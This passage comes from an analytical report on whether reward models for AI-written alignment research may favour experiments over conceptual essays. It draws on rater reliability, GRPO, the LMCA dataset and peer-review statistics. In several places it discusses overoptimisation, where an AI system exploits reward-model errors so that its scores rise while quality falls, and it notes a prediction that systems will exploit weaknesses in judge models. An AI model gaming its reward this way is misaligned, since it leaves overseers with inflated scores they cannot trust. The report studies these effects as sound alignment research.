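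The assumption of equal averages matters more. Wang and colleagues point out that Bradley-Terry rewards can only be compared between answers to the same prompt, because adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt doesn't change how well they explain the raters' choices. If raters only compare essays with essays and experiments with experiments, on separate prompts, their choices don't show which kind deserves more reward on average. Raters would have to compare essays with experiments to settle this, and the results could offset the shift or make it worse. At β = 0.5, essays would regain half of the mix if their average reward were 0.34 higher than that of experiments, the gap the model learns when raters prefer one work to another 58% of the time. If it were 0.34 lower, essays would make up about 21% of the mix.

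The shift also happens only if the prompt leaves the system free to choose what kind of work to produce, as a request for useful alignment research does. If the prompt asks for an essay, raters' doubt can only weaken learning. At β = 0.5, the share of good papers would rise from 50% to 94% when the prompt asks for empirical work but only to 69% when it asks for an essay.

### Penalties for disagreement between reward models

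Some methods do subtract points for doubt, for a good reason. A system trained for long enough on a reward model tends to find its errors, so that its scores keep rising while the true quality of its work falls. This problem is called overoptimisation. To prevent it, Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and used

reward = average score − λ × variance of the scores

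with λ = 0.5 in their main tests. They also tried a stricter rule that takes the lowest of the five scores.

Suppose five reward models give an experiment scores of 0.9, 1, 1, 1 and 1.1, and an essay scores of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. Both average 1, but the variance is 0.004 for the experiment and 0.5 for the essay. Subtracting λ times the variance, with λ = 0.5, leaves the experiment's reward almost unchanged and lowers the essay's to 0.75. The stricter rule, which uses the lowest score, gives the experiment 0.9 and the essay 0. Because training weights each output by the exponential of its reward divided by β, even the milder penalty of 0.25 reduces the essay's weight by about 39% when β = 0.5.

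Coste and colleagues used a larger reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and flipped 25% of its choices to imitate disagreement between raters. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, averaging the five reward models still led to overoptimisation, but both cautious rules prevented it. A developer could therefore adopt such a penalty to prevent overoptimisation, without having any view about conceptual research.

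But disagreement between reward models is different from disagreement between raters. Five models trained on the same large set of comparisons could all learn that experts prefer one essay 60% of the time. Their variance would then be close to zero, and the penalty would not reflect the experts' doubt. The models are more likely to disagree about works unlike those in their training data. If an earlier filter has removed half of the essays, the models have fewer examples to learn from, and the penalty may then lower the rewards of new essays. The filter and the penalty could therefore produce a legibility bias together, even if each looks harmless alone.

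Zhang and colleagues built reward models that come closer to measuring raters' doubt, because they predict both the average opinion of an answer and how widely opinions will spread. At identifying pairs of answers that raters disagreed about, the best models scored about 0.62 on one dataset and 0.65 on the other. The researchers suggest removing such pairs from training or handling them specially. A developer who subtracted the predicted spread from the reward would directly penalise work that raters are unsure about, whatever its merit.

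It is unclear how often developers use penalties of this kind. Coste and colleagues trained a small model with 1.4 billion parameters. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) lists several other studies that subtract the variance, but describes the extra memory and computation needed to run several reward models as a drawback, and looks for a measure of uncertainty that needs less of both. These papers show that researchers have used the penalty, but not that companies apply it to AI systems that do alignment work.

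### Comparing outputs within a group

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a training method that compares the rewards of several outputs the system writes for the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes outputs with a positive result more probable and those with a negative result less probable.

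Subtracting the group's mean reward ensures that essays aren't penalized merely for having low rewards on average. Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also undo the shrinkage from pairwise training. Rewards of 0.20 and −0.20 for good and bad essays become 1 and −1, as do rewards of 0.69 and −0.69 for good and bad experiments. If the reward model ranks essays correctly, the system can learn as much from essays as from experiments.

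However, the division also magnifies any noise in the rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as true quality plus an error, and shows that the division can turn very small differences into large ones when the error is large compared with the differences in quality. Leaving out the division improved results when rewards were noisy and closely spaced, but made little difference on mathematics problems with exact checks. *RAGEN-2* (2026) finds the same problem for prompts whose outputs all receive similar rewards, and proves a lower bound on the noise in the resulting updates, which rises as the variance of the rewards falls.

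*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a grader who marks each output simply as good or bad. Let J be the share of good outputs marked good minus the share of bad outputs marked good. The average advantage of a good output over a bad one is J divided by the standard deviation of the marks. Suppose half of the outputs are good, and the grader is right 80% of the time about experiments and 60% about essays. J is 0.6 for experiments and 0.2 for essays, and the standard deviation is 0.5 for both, so the advantage of good work is 1.2 for experiments and 0.4 for essays. The system therefore gets a signal a third as strong from essays, although both kinds of work are marked good half of the time. In this analysis, noise slows learning, a J of 0 stops it, and a grader who is wrong more often than right reverses it.

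*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) concludes that noise in the rewards also lowers the success rate a system finally reaches, however long training lasts, though the system still improves on its starting model. This agrees with the example above, where the penalty for moving away from the starting model held the share of good essays at 69%.

When the prompt doesn't specify the kind of work, slower learning on essays can also shift the system's output towards experiments. Suppose one group contains good and bad experiments and good and bad essays, with the Bradley-Terry rewards used earlier. Both kinds earn the same reward on average, so the first update favours neither. But it raises the probability of good experiments more than that of good essays. After some updates, the average experiment is better than the average essay and earns more reward, so the system starts to produce more experiments.

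Noisy marks have a more direct effect when most of the work is good. If 90% of each kind is good, the grader in the example approves 74% of the experiments and 58% of the essays, which puts essays at a disadvantage in a mixed group. If only 10% is good, the grader approves 26% of the experiments and 42% of the essays, so essays have the advantage. As with shrinkage, doubt lowers the rewards of a strong author and raises those of a weak one.

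### Learners that avoid variable options

The way a system samples its own work could add a further bias. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) explain why people and organisations that learn by trial and error come to avoid risky and unfamiliar options, even if they have no dislike of risk. They call this the hot stove effect. A learner who has bad luck with an option stops trying it and never finds out that it was better than it seemed. The learner soon corrects an overestimate caused by good luck, because they keep trying the option.

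*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2020) shows that the effect remains even if the learner tries a disappointing option less often instead of dropping it. In Denrell's example, an option's results have a true average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average result was positive but only once more if it was negative. On average, the learner ends up believing that the option is worth −0.14. This error is proportional to the standard deviation. For the raw ratings assumed earlier, which have standard deviations of 1.29 for experiments and 1.83 for essays, it would be −0.18 and −0.26 respectively.

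Simple learning algorithms behave the same way. *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) studies an algorithm that picks the option with the best average reward so far, except for a shrinking share of choices made at random. When one option always gives a reward of 0 and another gives 1 or −1 with equal probability, the algorithm eventually chooses the safe one almost every time. This preference can last for some time even when the risky option has a higher average reward. In simulations where both options vary, the preference for the safer one remains but is weaker.

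These learners would keep one running average for essays and another for experiments, but reward training changes the probabilities of a language model's outputs, usually in small steps based on many samples. Denrell and March find that slower adaptation reduces the bias. The penalty for moving away from the starting model should help too, since it keeps the model writing some essays.

The baseline, the number that the training algorithm subtracts from each reward, also matters a lot. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) shows that with a low baseline, a learner tends to repeat what it has already tried and can settle on a worse option. A higher baseline makes it more likely to switch to other options. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) finds that when rewards have no noise, subtracting the expected reward can ensure that the learner reaches the best option. GRPO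 subtracts the group's average reward, which estimates the expected reward, so a system trained with it should be less prone to the hot stove effect than the simple learners above.

The effect is more dangerous when ratings are being collected. Suppose a developer regularly asks experts to rate the system's latest work and updates the reward model with their answers. If the reward model starts out overrating essays, the system writes many of them, and the experts' ratings correct the error. If it starts out underrating essays, the system writes few, so the experts rate few and the error can last. Noisier essay ratings make large errors in both directions more likely at the start, but only the underestimates tend to persist.

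### Effort and the better-measured task

An author who divides limited effort between tasks has another reason to prefer easily rated work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test results. Critics feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills that tests measure and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In their model, an employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured performance, and a worker divides attention between several tasks. If attending to one task makes it harder to attend to the others, a higher bonus for one task takes effort away from the rest.

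Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a builder who renovates a home. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy or care, and the job is worthless without them. Any bonus for punctuality leads the builder to put all effort into speed. They prove that the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. When tasks can be separated, they suggest giving the easily measured ones to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another.

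The assumption of limited attention fits a trained model quite well, since a research report has limited length and the system has limited computation. If the reward model responds more strongly to the quality of experiments, training will favour reports that devote their space to experiments. The premise about choice allows for this drift within a fixed assignment.

Noise alone would not have this effect on a trained model. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that when tasks do not compete for attention, the best bonus falls as noise rises, because risk-averse workers want compensation for uncertain pay. That reason does not apply to a model, and raw scores reward equal improvements equally on average. The incentive weakens only if some step narrows the reward gap between good and bad conceptual work, as pairwise training does. With gaps of 1.39 for experiments and 0.41 for arguments, replacing a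 bad argument with a good one raises the reward less than a third as much as replacing a bad experiment with a good one.

The fixed wage fits language models less well. It works for the builder because people in the economic model do some work without a bonus and will divide it as their employer asks. A language model learns nothing from a reward that is the same for every output, so a flat reward would not improve or worsen its research. A developer could still reward the experiments in a report and rely on instructions to protect the space for argument, but training would then favour following those instructions with as little effort as possible.

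## Experiments on rating conceptual arguments

The reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 used so far are only illustrations. Cooper and colleagues measured how consistently experts score short conceptual arguments by giving several experts the same texts and comparing their scores. Their dataset, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), comes closest to a direct test of the premise that empirical research is easier to rate, although it covers only conceptual work.

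### Positions, critiques and seven criteria

Each entry in LMCA consists of a position, a critique meant to refute it, and experts' ratings of the critique. The September 2025 paper describes 951 rated critiques of 442 positions, on subjects such as ethics, philosophy of mind, politics, decision theory and AI safety. Many of the positions come from books, magazines, blogs and students' coursework. Language models wrote about half of the critiques.

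The experts rate critiques rather than conclusions because people who disagree about a conclusion can still agree on the strength of a critique. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most good overall, and Bob objects that the theory runs into trouble when the amounts of good are infinite. Supporters and opponents of utilitarianism can both see that Bob has a sensible point, and that it becomes nearly irrelevant if Alice has limited her theory to finite cases.

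In one entry, the position claims to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts, which many philosophers think is impossible. It says that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore ought to marry Madeline. The critique replies that the first premise already contains an "ought". This reply fails, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three experts rated it on seven criteria, each from 0 to 1, and so did Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4:

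| Criterion | What it measures | Three experts | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the claims under attack | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims | 0, 0, 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true | 0.2, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down its meaning | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Dead weight | How much of it adds nothing | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
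| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one point | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.9 |

According to another critique of the same position, the problem is the premise that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, because it implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The same experts gave this critique overall scores of 0.95, 1 and 1.

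Raters multiply a critique's strength by the centrality of the claim it attacks, then adjust the result for insight, clarity and errors to get the overall score. They use the product because they often can't tell whether a critique makes a strong point against a minor claim or a weak point against a central one.

Under some of the scoring rules, doubt about meaning lowers the score. If a position has two equally plausible readings and a critique refutes only one of them, the critique should get a very low score. An AI system trained on such scores would therefore score higher by attacking clear positions than ambiguous ones, even if the ambiguous ones mattered more. This would be a legibility bias within conceptual work, and it could arise even if all the raters agreed.

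### How far the raters agreed

Cooper and colleagues measure the distance between two people's ratings of a critique as a weighted sum of the gaps between their scores:

distance = 0.5 × gap in overall score + 0.2 × gap in strength × centrality + 0.1 × gap in correctness + 0.1 × gap in clarity + 0.05 × gap in dead weight + 0.05 × gap in single issue

A distance of 0 means identical ratings, and the maximum is 1. If the person whose ratings serve as the standard rates a critique's clarity below 0.5, only the overall and clarity scores count, with equal weight. In the Aunt Dahlia example, the distance between Claude Opus 4 and the main rater, Emery Cooper, is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73. The expert who gave the critique 0.05 overall is 0.045 away from her.

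Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques. Caspar Oesterheld rated 209 of these, and his ratings differed from her first ratings by 0.139 on average. Two raters would differ by about this much if they were 0.2 apart on both the overall score and the product of strength and centrality, and agreed on everything else. On the same critiques, the ratings from OpenAI's GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed from hers by 0.208. Two other experts, who rated 127 and 103 critiques, differed from her by 0.159 and 0.151, compared with 0.204 and 0.211 for GPT-5. So all three experts' ratings were closer to Cooper's than GPT-5's were, but the experts still disagreed with her to some extent.

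In a separate test, four experts independently rated the same 52 critiques, and two more rated some of them. The raters then discussed their scores for seven or eight hours over two meetings. They could revise their ratings for reasons to do with the arguments, but not just because others disagreed. The raters' average distances from the final average rating ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5's distance was 0.169.

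These figures probably overstate the agreement somewhat. The final average includes each rater's own final scores, which pulls the average towards each of them. Discussion can also replace independent errors with a shared one, for example if the most confident rater is wrong.

But much of the improvement did not depend on discussion. Emery Cooper rechecked most of her ratings before she saw anyone else's, which reduced the distance between her ratings and the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. She could see scores from the best AI judges while rechecking, but these seemed to help much less than the rechecking itself. Some of the noise in expert ratings therefore seems to come from oversights that a rater can correct alone.

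Three large disagreements remained after the discussion. In one, the raters still found each other's readings of the text implausible. Another was about whether lack of money can make someone unfree. The critique included a comparison between a person born without legs and a person whose government had removed their legs at birth. Its point was that it would be odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. The four overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how intuitive the raters found this argument.

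The last disagreement was about a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. Overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because raters disagreed about whether anyone who made the proposal would already have taken this into account.

### Why the raters disagreed

Across the dataset, the biggest source of persistent disagreement was how to interpret the texts, especially the critiques. For example, a critique may be vague but point towards an objection that the rater already knows to be good. The rater then has to decide whether the critique makes that objection or only comes close to it. Cooper and colleagues found this particularly difficult with critiques by language models, which sometimes made a correct point and then revealed a misunderstanding of it.

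Raters also have to decide what background knowledge to use. One position compares selecting a deaf embryo during fertility treatment with deafening a newborn baby. The critique of this position relies on the view that an act is wrong only if it harms some particular person. Many people find this view intuitive, but philosophers have raised serious objections to it. The critique looks strong to a rater who ignores these objections and weaker to one who takes them into account.

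Conflicting intuitions about the conclusion caused much less disagreement than differing interpretations did. In the test on 52 critiques, the experts largely agreed on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views about whether its conclusion was true. This supports the dataset's underlying thesis that people disagree less about arguments than about conclusions.

If unclear texts cause most of the disagreement, writers can make conceptual work easier to rate by stating their conclusion, their assumptions and their answers to known objections. Cooper and colleagues suggest that critiques would be easier to judge if the positions they address came with more background, because raters would know what they may assume. Training on ratings might then push an AI system towards writing more explicit essays, which would often be an improvement.

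Scores in the middle of the scale are another source of noise. Between about 0.2 and 0.8 for strength, raters sometimes differed by up to 0.3 and could find no concrete reason, while differences near the ends usually had a clear explanation. This could become a problem as an AI system improves, because more of its arguments might be neither worthless nor decisive.

### The 2026 release and what it implies about reliability

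*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) describes a larger version of LMCA, with 1,461 arguments against 560 positions and 2,140 expert ratings. The researchers, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and from Anthropic, use this version to measure how well language models judge arguments.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that a model's score on this version is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. The 2025 paper reported distances instead, so its figures can't be compared directly with these scores. Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would score only about 85, because expert ratings are noisy.

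This estimate gives a rough idea of the reliability of the ratings. If each rating is the true quality plus an independent error, the scores of a judge who knew the true quality would correlate with the ratings at the square root of their reliability. A correlation of 0.85 therefore implies a reliability of 0.85², or about 0.72. This is much higher than the 0.3 assumed earlier for conceptual work, and also above the 0.6 assumed for empirical work. If the reliability were 0.72 for conceptual work and 0.6 for empirical work, selecting the works with the highest shrunken scores would favour conceptual research.

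However, the quality of the critiques in LMCA varies a great deal, which raises the reliability of the ratings. In the 2025 version, critiques by language models were disproportionately weak, while long critiques by the researchers themselves were almost always strong. If an AI system produced critiques whose quality had half the standard deviation, and the raters' errors stayed the same size, reliability would fall from 0.72 to about 0.39. The raters didn't see who had written a critique, but they could often tell when a language model had, which may also have helped them agree.

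One person rated almost everything, and most of the other raters belonged to the team that built the dataset. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have disagreed more about conclusions. A harder test would include both raters who think conceptual alignment work is nearly irrelevant and raters who think it is nearly all that matters.

LMCA also tests a narrower judgment than a developer would need to make about research. Raters judge how much a critique damages a particular position, but not whether the position was worth discussing, so a perfect refutation of a trivial claim can score 1. Someone who rates an essay on what it means for an agent to accept correction must also judge whether the question matters, whether the essay's concepts are useful, and whether the work could lead to further results. Experts could easily agree about each objection to a research agenda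 and still disagree about the agenda's overall value.

Most of the texts aren't about alignment either. According to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, an announcement from November 2025, only a small minority of the entries were then about areas such as AI safety and decision theory, though the team planned to increase their share.

LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. Another 20% comes from ACCoRD, which checks whether a model's answers are consistent, for instance whether it ever rates "A and B" as more probable than A alone. The remaining 20% comes from DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, some of them about situations where others can predict what a model will do or where it interacts with copies of itself.

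Cooper and colleagues estimate that the highest achievable score on the index is about 91. As of 10 August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the best score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. The team updates the scores on its website, so later models may have scored higher. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024 with no sign of flattening, and the team loosely estimated that models would begin to approach the ceiling on LMCA in about a year.

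Progress was faster on DTBench, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the questions correctly. Decision theory is close to agent foundations, but the DTBench questions in the index have right answers. Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of the questions, and Emery Cooper independently checked all of them. That they could write questions with right answers fits the earlier point that ratings of agent foundations should be least reliable where the work consists of arguments rather than theorems or worked problems.

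### A judge trained on the ratings

The agreement among these experts depended on their skill, a detailed scoring guide and a lot of time. A developer who replaces them with a language model may get quite different scores. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an experiment in which researchers asked the language model Qwen 3.6-27B to rate LMCA critiques, then trained it on some of the expert ratings and tested it on critiques it had not seen.

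One of the test sets contained 100 critiques that an expert had rated at 0.1 or below, so they were close to worthless. Before training, the model overrated most of them:

| Worthless critiques | Number | Average score before training | Share scored 0.9 or more before training | Share scored 0.9 or more after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By language models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| By people | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

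The researchers suggest that the untrained model may have mistaken fluent or confident writing for good reasoning. The way the team built LMCA could also explain part of the gap between critiques by language models and those by people. The team used AI judges to select some of the critiques by language models, and deliberately included some that the judges overrated. The percentages also come from only one of five ways of dividing the data, and amount to about 17 critiques by language models and 4 by people.

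Even so, the untrained model's errors would have an effect opposite to the predicted bias. If a developer used such a judge to reward research, a fluent but worthless essay could get almost as much reward as a brilliant one. An AI system could then raise its reward by writing more essays without improving them. This resembles the earlier example of raters who all overrate essays, except that the worst essays gain the most. The system would also learn little about how to write a good essay, because a perfect score of 1 is only 0.28 above the average score for a worthless critique written by a language model.

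The experiment does not show that such a judge would favour essays over experiments. The researchers tested only critiques of arguments, and an untrained judge might overrate a fluent report of a badly designed experiment just as much. A developer can catch some bad experiments by rerunning the code, but this does not help if the judge reads only the report.

Training improved the judge on all five divisions of the data and, on average, closed about half of the gap between the original model and a much stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8. The improvement persisted when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the judge had not simply memorised the style of the originals. The results for Mandarin translations were mixed, but in a follow-up on one division of the data, longer training greatly improved the judge in both languages.

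A trained judge may still treat difficult arguments differently from easy ones. Cooper and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that some ways of scoring a judge reward it for staying near the middle of the scale. Suppose all the experts' scores are 0 or 1, and a judge picks the right one 80% of the time. Its average squared error is 0.2 if it answers 0 or 1, but 0.16 if it answers 0.17 or 0.83. Training a judge to minimise squared error therefore teaches it to move its scores towards the middle for arguments it cannot assess well.

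Training could thus replace one distortion with another. The judge may stop giving bad essays too much reward but start giving the best essays too little, because it isn't sure that they are good. Which distortion occurs depends on the judge's skill and the training method, even when the expert ratings are the same. The paper on the trained judge proposes using such judges as reward models as a next step, and predicts that AI systems will find ways to exploit their weaknesses.

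### Agreement on ideas for empirical research

To test the premise about ratings, we also need to know how well experts agree about empirical work. Studies of journal and conference review provide some evidence, but few concern alignment. *LigBench* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a closer parallel to LMCA. It studies research ideas in machine learning, where most work is empirical, and had a language model compare ideas in pairs after reducing each one to its aim, main advance, methods and planned experiments.

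Several PhD-level AI researchers compared 100 of the same pairs. The model agreed with them about overall quality on 71% of pairs, about soundness on 73% and about the size of the contribution on 79%. Guessing would give about 50%. In another test, Wang and colleagues compared various models' judgments with reviewers' scores for 269 pairs of conference papers. GPT-5 picked the paper with the higher overall rating 82% of the time.

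The 2025 LMCA paper includes a similar test, in which models ranked critiques of the same position and mistakes counted for more when the human scores were further apart. GPT-5's error was 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random scores. Random scores should put about half of the pairs in the wrong order, so GPT-5 got roughly 77% of the comparisons right, weighted by the gap in human scores.

The 82% and 77% figures are close, but we can't conclude that empirical and conceptual work are about equally easy to rate. The weighting raises the LMCA figure, because large gaps are usually easier to see. Most LMCA critiques had only one rater, while conference papers usually have several, whose average is less noisy. The conference reviewers had also read the full papers, whereas GPT-5 saw only summaries of the ideas.

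A more basic problem is that these figures measure how often a model agrees with people, not how often people agree with each other. Suppose two independent experts from the same pool judged each pair in the LigBench test. If a model can match one expert's choice 71% of the time, the two experts must agree at least 59% of the time, but they could also agree almost always. Given that range, empirical ideas could be either easier or harder to rate than conceptual arguments.

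Even a precise figure would measure agreement about ideas for experiments, which lack the evidence that makes empirical work easy to check. Experts have to guess whether a proposed experiment will work and whether its result will matter. Once it is finished, they can look at the data and perhaps repeat the experiment, so they may agree more about finished experiments than about proposals.

### A matched comparison

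Neither LMCA nor LigBench asked the same experts to rate both empirical and conceptual alignment research, so neither can measure the difference that the premise describes. A study that did so could collect an experimental report and a conceptual essay on each of a set of alignment questions. For the question of whether AI systems accept correction, these might resemble the benchmark study and the essay in the opening case. The reports and essays should be similar in length and in their authors' skill, and both should range from poor to excellent, as far as anyone can tell in advance.

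Experts from both schools would then rate every work independently on the same scale and state their confidence. If they rated some works again a few months later, without seeing their earlier scores, the researchers could separate each expert's inconsistency from real disagreement between experts. The researchers would need to report the size of raters' errors as well as reliability, since reliability might differ only because one kind of work varied more in quality.

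Agreement between experts would not reveal errors that they all share. The researchers could look for such errors by planting known flaws in some works, such as a test that the model under study can recognise as a test, or an argument with an unstated change in the meaning of a term. If most experts missed the flaws in experiments but caught those in essays, high agreement on the experiments' scores would be a poor reason to trust them.

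With 50 works of each kind and four experts per work, such a study would have roughly a five-in-six chance of detecting a difference between reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 at the 5% significance level. That would take 400 ratings, fewer than LMCA already contains, although a research report takes much longer to rate than a short critique. For a similar chance of detecting a difference between 0.6 and 0.5, the study would need more than 350 works of each kind.

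## The record of peer review

No matched comparison of this kind seems to exist for alignment research. But journals, conferences and funders have collected expert ratings of research for decades, in fields from biology to philosophy. A developer who wanted ratings of AI-written research would probably hire similar experts and use similar scales, so these records give a rough idea of how noisy and biased the ratings might be.

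### Agreement on largely empirical work

Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 70 estimates of reviewer agreement from 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. On average, a single review had a reliability of 0.34, so only about a third of the variation in ratings came from differences between manuscripts. Most of the estimates came from the social, medical and natural sciences, where research is largely empirical. The true average may be lower, because small studies reported more agreement than large ones, and Bornmann and colleagues suspect that small studies get published mainly when they find high agreement.

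NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has twice tested whether its reviewers agree by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014 and revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report the second, from 2021, in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

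| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 26% | 23% |
| The same figure if committees had decided at random | 37.5% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about 50% | about 51% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The correlations are for averages of several reviews, which are more reliable than single reviews. If reviewers' errors are independent,

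reliability of the average of k reviews = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the reliability of one review. Papers usually had at least three reviews per committee, so correlations of 0.55 and 0.59 imply that a single review had a reliability of about 0.3 or less. This is close to the average that Bornmann and colleagues found for journals.

These figures weaken the premise that raters score empirical work more reliably than conceptual work. A reliability of 0.3 is what the earlier examples assumed for conceptual work, and less than half the 0.72 implied for the short philosophical critiques in LMCA. Averaging three reviews, each with a reliability of 0.34, gives 0.61, which is about what those examples assumed for empirical work, so a developer might need three experts per experimental paper to reach that level.

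However, the comparison with LMCA is loose, because a conference reviewer has to judge a whole paper's novelty and importance as well as its soundness. NeurIPS also accepts theoretical papers, and Beygelzimer and colleagues do not report results for these separately. They asked senior committee members about papers on which the committees had disagreed, and 48% of the answers called the paper borderline. In other cases, the committees disagreed about the value of the contribution, or one of them found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as a flawed method or an incorrect proof. Referees can therefore disagree about crisp matters too, if some of them don't check the work.

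Discussion barely increased agreement between the two committees. In 2021, the correlation between their average scores was 0.575 before the discussion period and 0.586 after it. If a developer let raters confer, agreement within each group might rise considerably, but a second group might still reach different scores.

The two committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021, they chose 29 and 25 of the papers for oral or spotlight presentations, the highest honours, and only 3 papers were on both lists. Training that rewards only the best outputs would depend on such judgements, even if every output were an experiment.

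Cortes and Lawrence also checked whether the scores from 2014 predicted later influence. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation between score and citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores did tend to get more citations. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of merit, and the accepted papers had a narrower range of scores, which makes any correlation harder to detect. Still, a reward model trained on such ratings might teach an AI system to avoid bad experiments without teaching it to do important ones.

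### Differences between fields

The legibility bias depends on a difference in reliability, so low agreement everywhere does not rule it out. Bornmann and colleagues tested for differences between disciplines and found none. If reliability is about 0.33 in the social sciences, their margin of error allows a figure between about 0.19 and 0.45 in the natural sciences, which excludes a gap as large as 0.6 versus 0.3 but not a smaller one. Their categories did not include the humanities, where a lack of experiments should matter most.

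Domenic Cicchetti's 1991 review, *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions*, contrasted focused specialities, such as nuclear physics and behavioural neuroscience, with diffuse fields, such as cross-disciplinary physics and social psychology. In diffuse fields, journal referees agreed more about what to reject than about what to accept, while in focused ones he inferred the opposite. Both groups include plenty of experimental work, so if he was right, the reliability of ratings in agent foundations would depend more on whether its specialists share standards than on whether they run experiments.

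Studies of grant review do include the humanities. In Australian data cited in *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, the reliability of a single rating was nearly the same in the humanities and social sciences (0.21) as in the sciences (0.19). Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012), in *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*, analysed 23,414 ratings of 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund on a scale from 0 to 100. The overall reliability was 0.26, ranging from 0.18 in the biosciences to 0.32 in the humanities.

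Their statistical model can also separate real differences between proposals from reviewers' errors. The figures below come from a version that adjusts for characteristics such as grant size, so the reliabilities differ slightly from the raw ones.

| Field | Reliability of one rating | Standard deviation of quality | Standard deviation of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 0.34 | 9.0 | 12.5 |
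| Social sciences | 0.23 | 8.4 | 15.6 |
| Natural sciences | 0.21 | 6.0 | 11.6 |
| Biosciences | 0.15 | 5.3 | 12.7 |

Reviewers made slightly larger errors in the humanities than in the natural sciences. But humanities proposals differed much more in quality, at least as reviewers saw it, and this made the ratings more reliable. Suppose a funder had one rating per proposal, shrank each rating towards a common average, and kept every proposal whose shrunken rating was at least 5 points above that average. With these figures, and if average quality were the same in both fields, about 17% of humanities proposals would pass, compared with about 3% of those in the natural sciences. If alignment essays resembled humanities proposals and alignment experiments resembled natural science proposals, shrinkage would favour essays.

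*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) seems to find the opposite of the Austrian result. In 89,284 reviews from four Norwegian funders, reviewers disagreed most in the humanities and least in mathematics and the natural sciences. The gap was small, 0.07 points on a seven-point scale, or about 13% of the average disagreement. The researchers had expected the same pattern as in Austria, although they had preregistered only the prediction that fields would differ.

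Much of the conflict comes from the choice of measure. Hesselberg and colleagues measured how far each rating was from the average for its application, which captures the size of reviewers' errors but not how much the applications differ in quality. The Austrian data show the same pattern on that measure, with errors about 8% larger in the humanities than in the natural sciences. Of the four Norwegian funders, the Foundation Dam had the smallest average disagreement but also the lowest reliability, 0.18, because its applications received very similar scores. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) reported good agreement on 24,897 European proposals, with a median average deviation of 5.4 points out of 100, but to work out the reliability we would also need to know how much the proposals differed.

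Neither country's data isolate conceptual work. Most humanities research is about sources and texts, and the Norwegian data group mathematics with laboratory science. Almost all of the Norwegian data used to compare fields also come from a single funder, the national research council.

In the Norwegian study, reviewers selected for specialist knowledge disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers, although Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted less disagreement. They suggest that experts notice more issues on which informed people can differ, and that experts may also have received the hardest applications. A developer who hired better-qualified raters might therefore get noisier scores.

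### Theory papers and reviewers' confidence at ICLR

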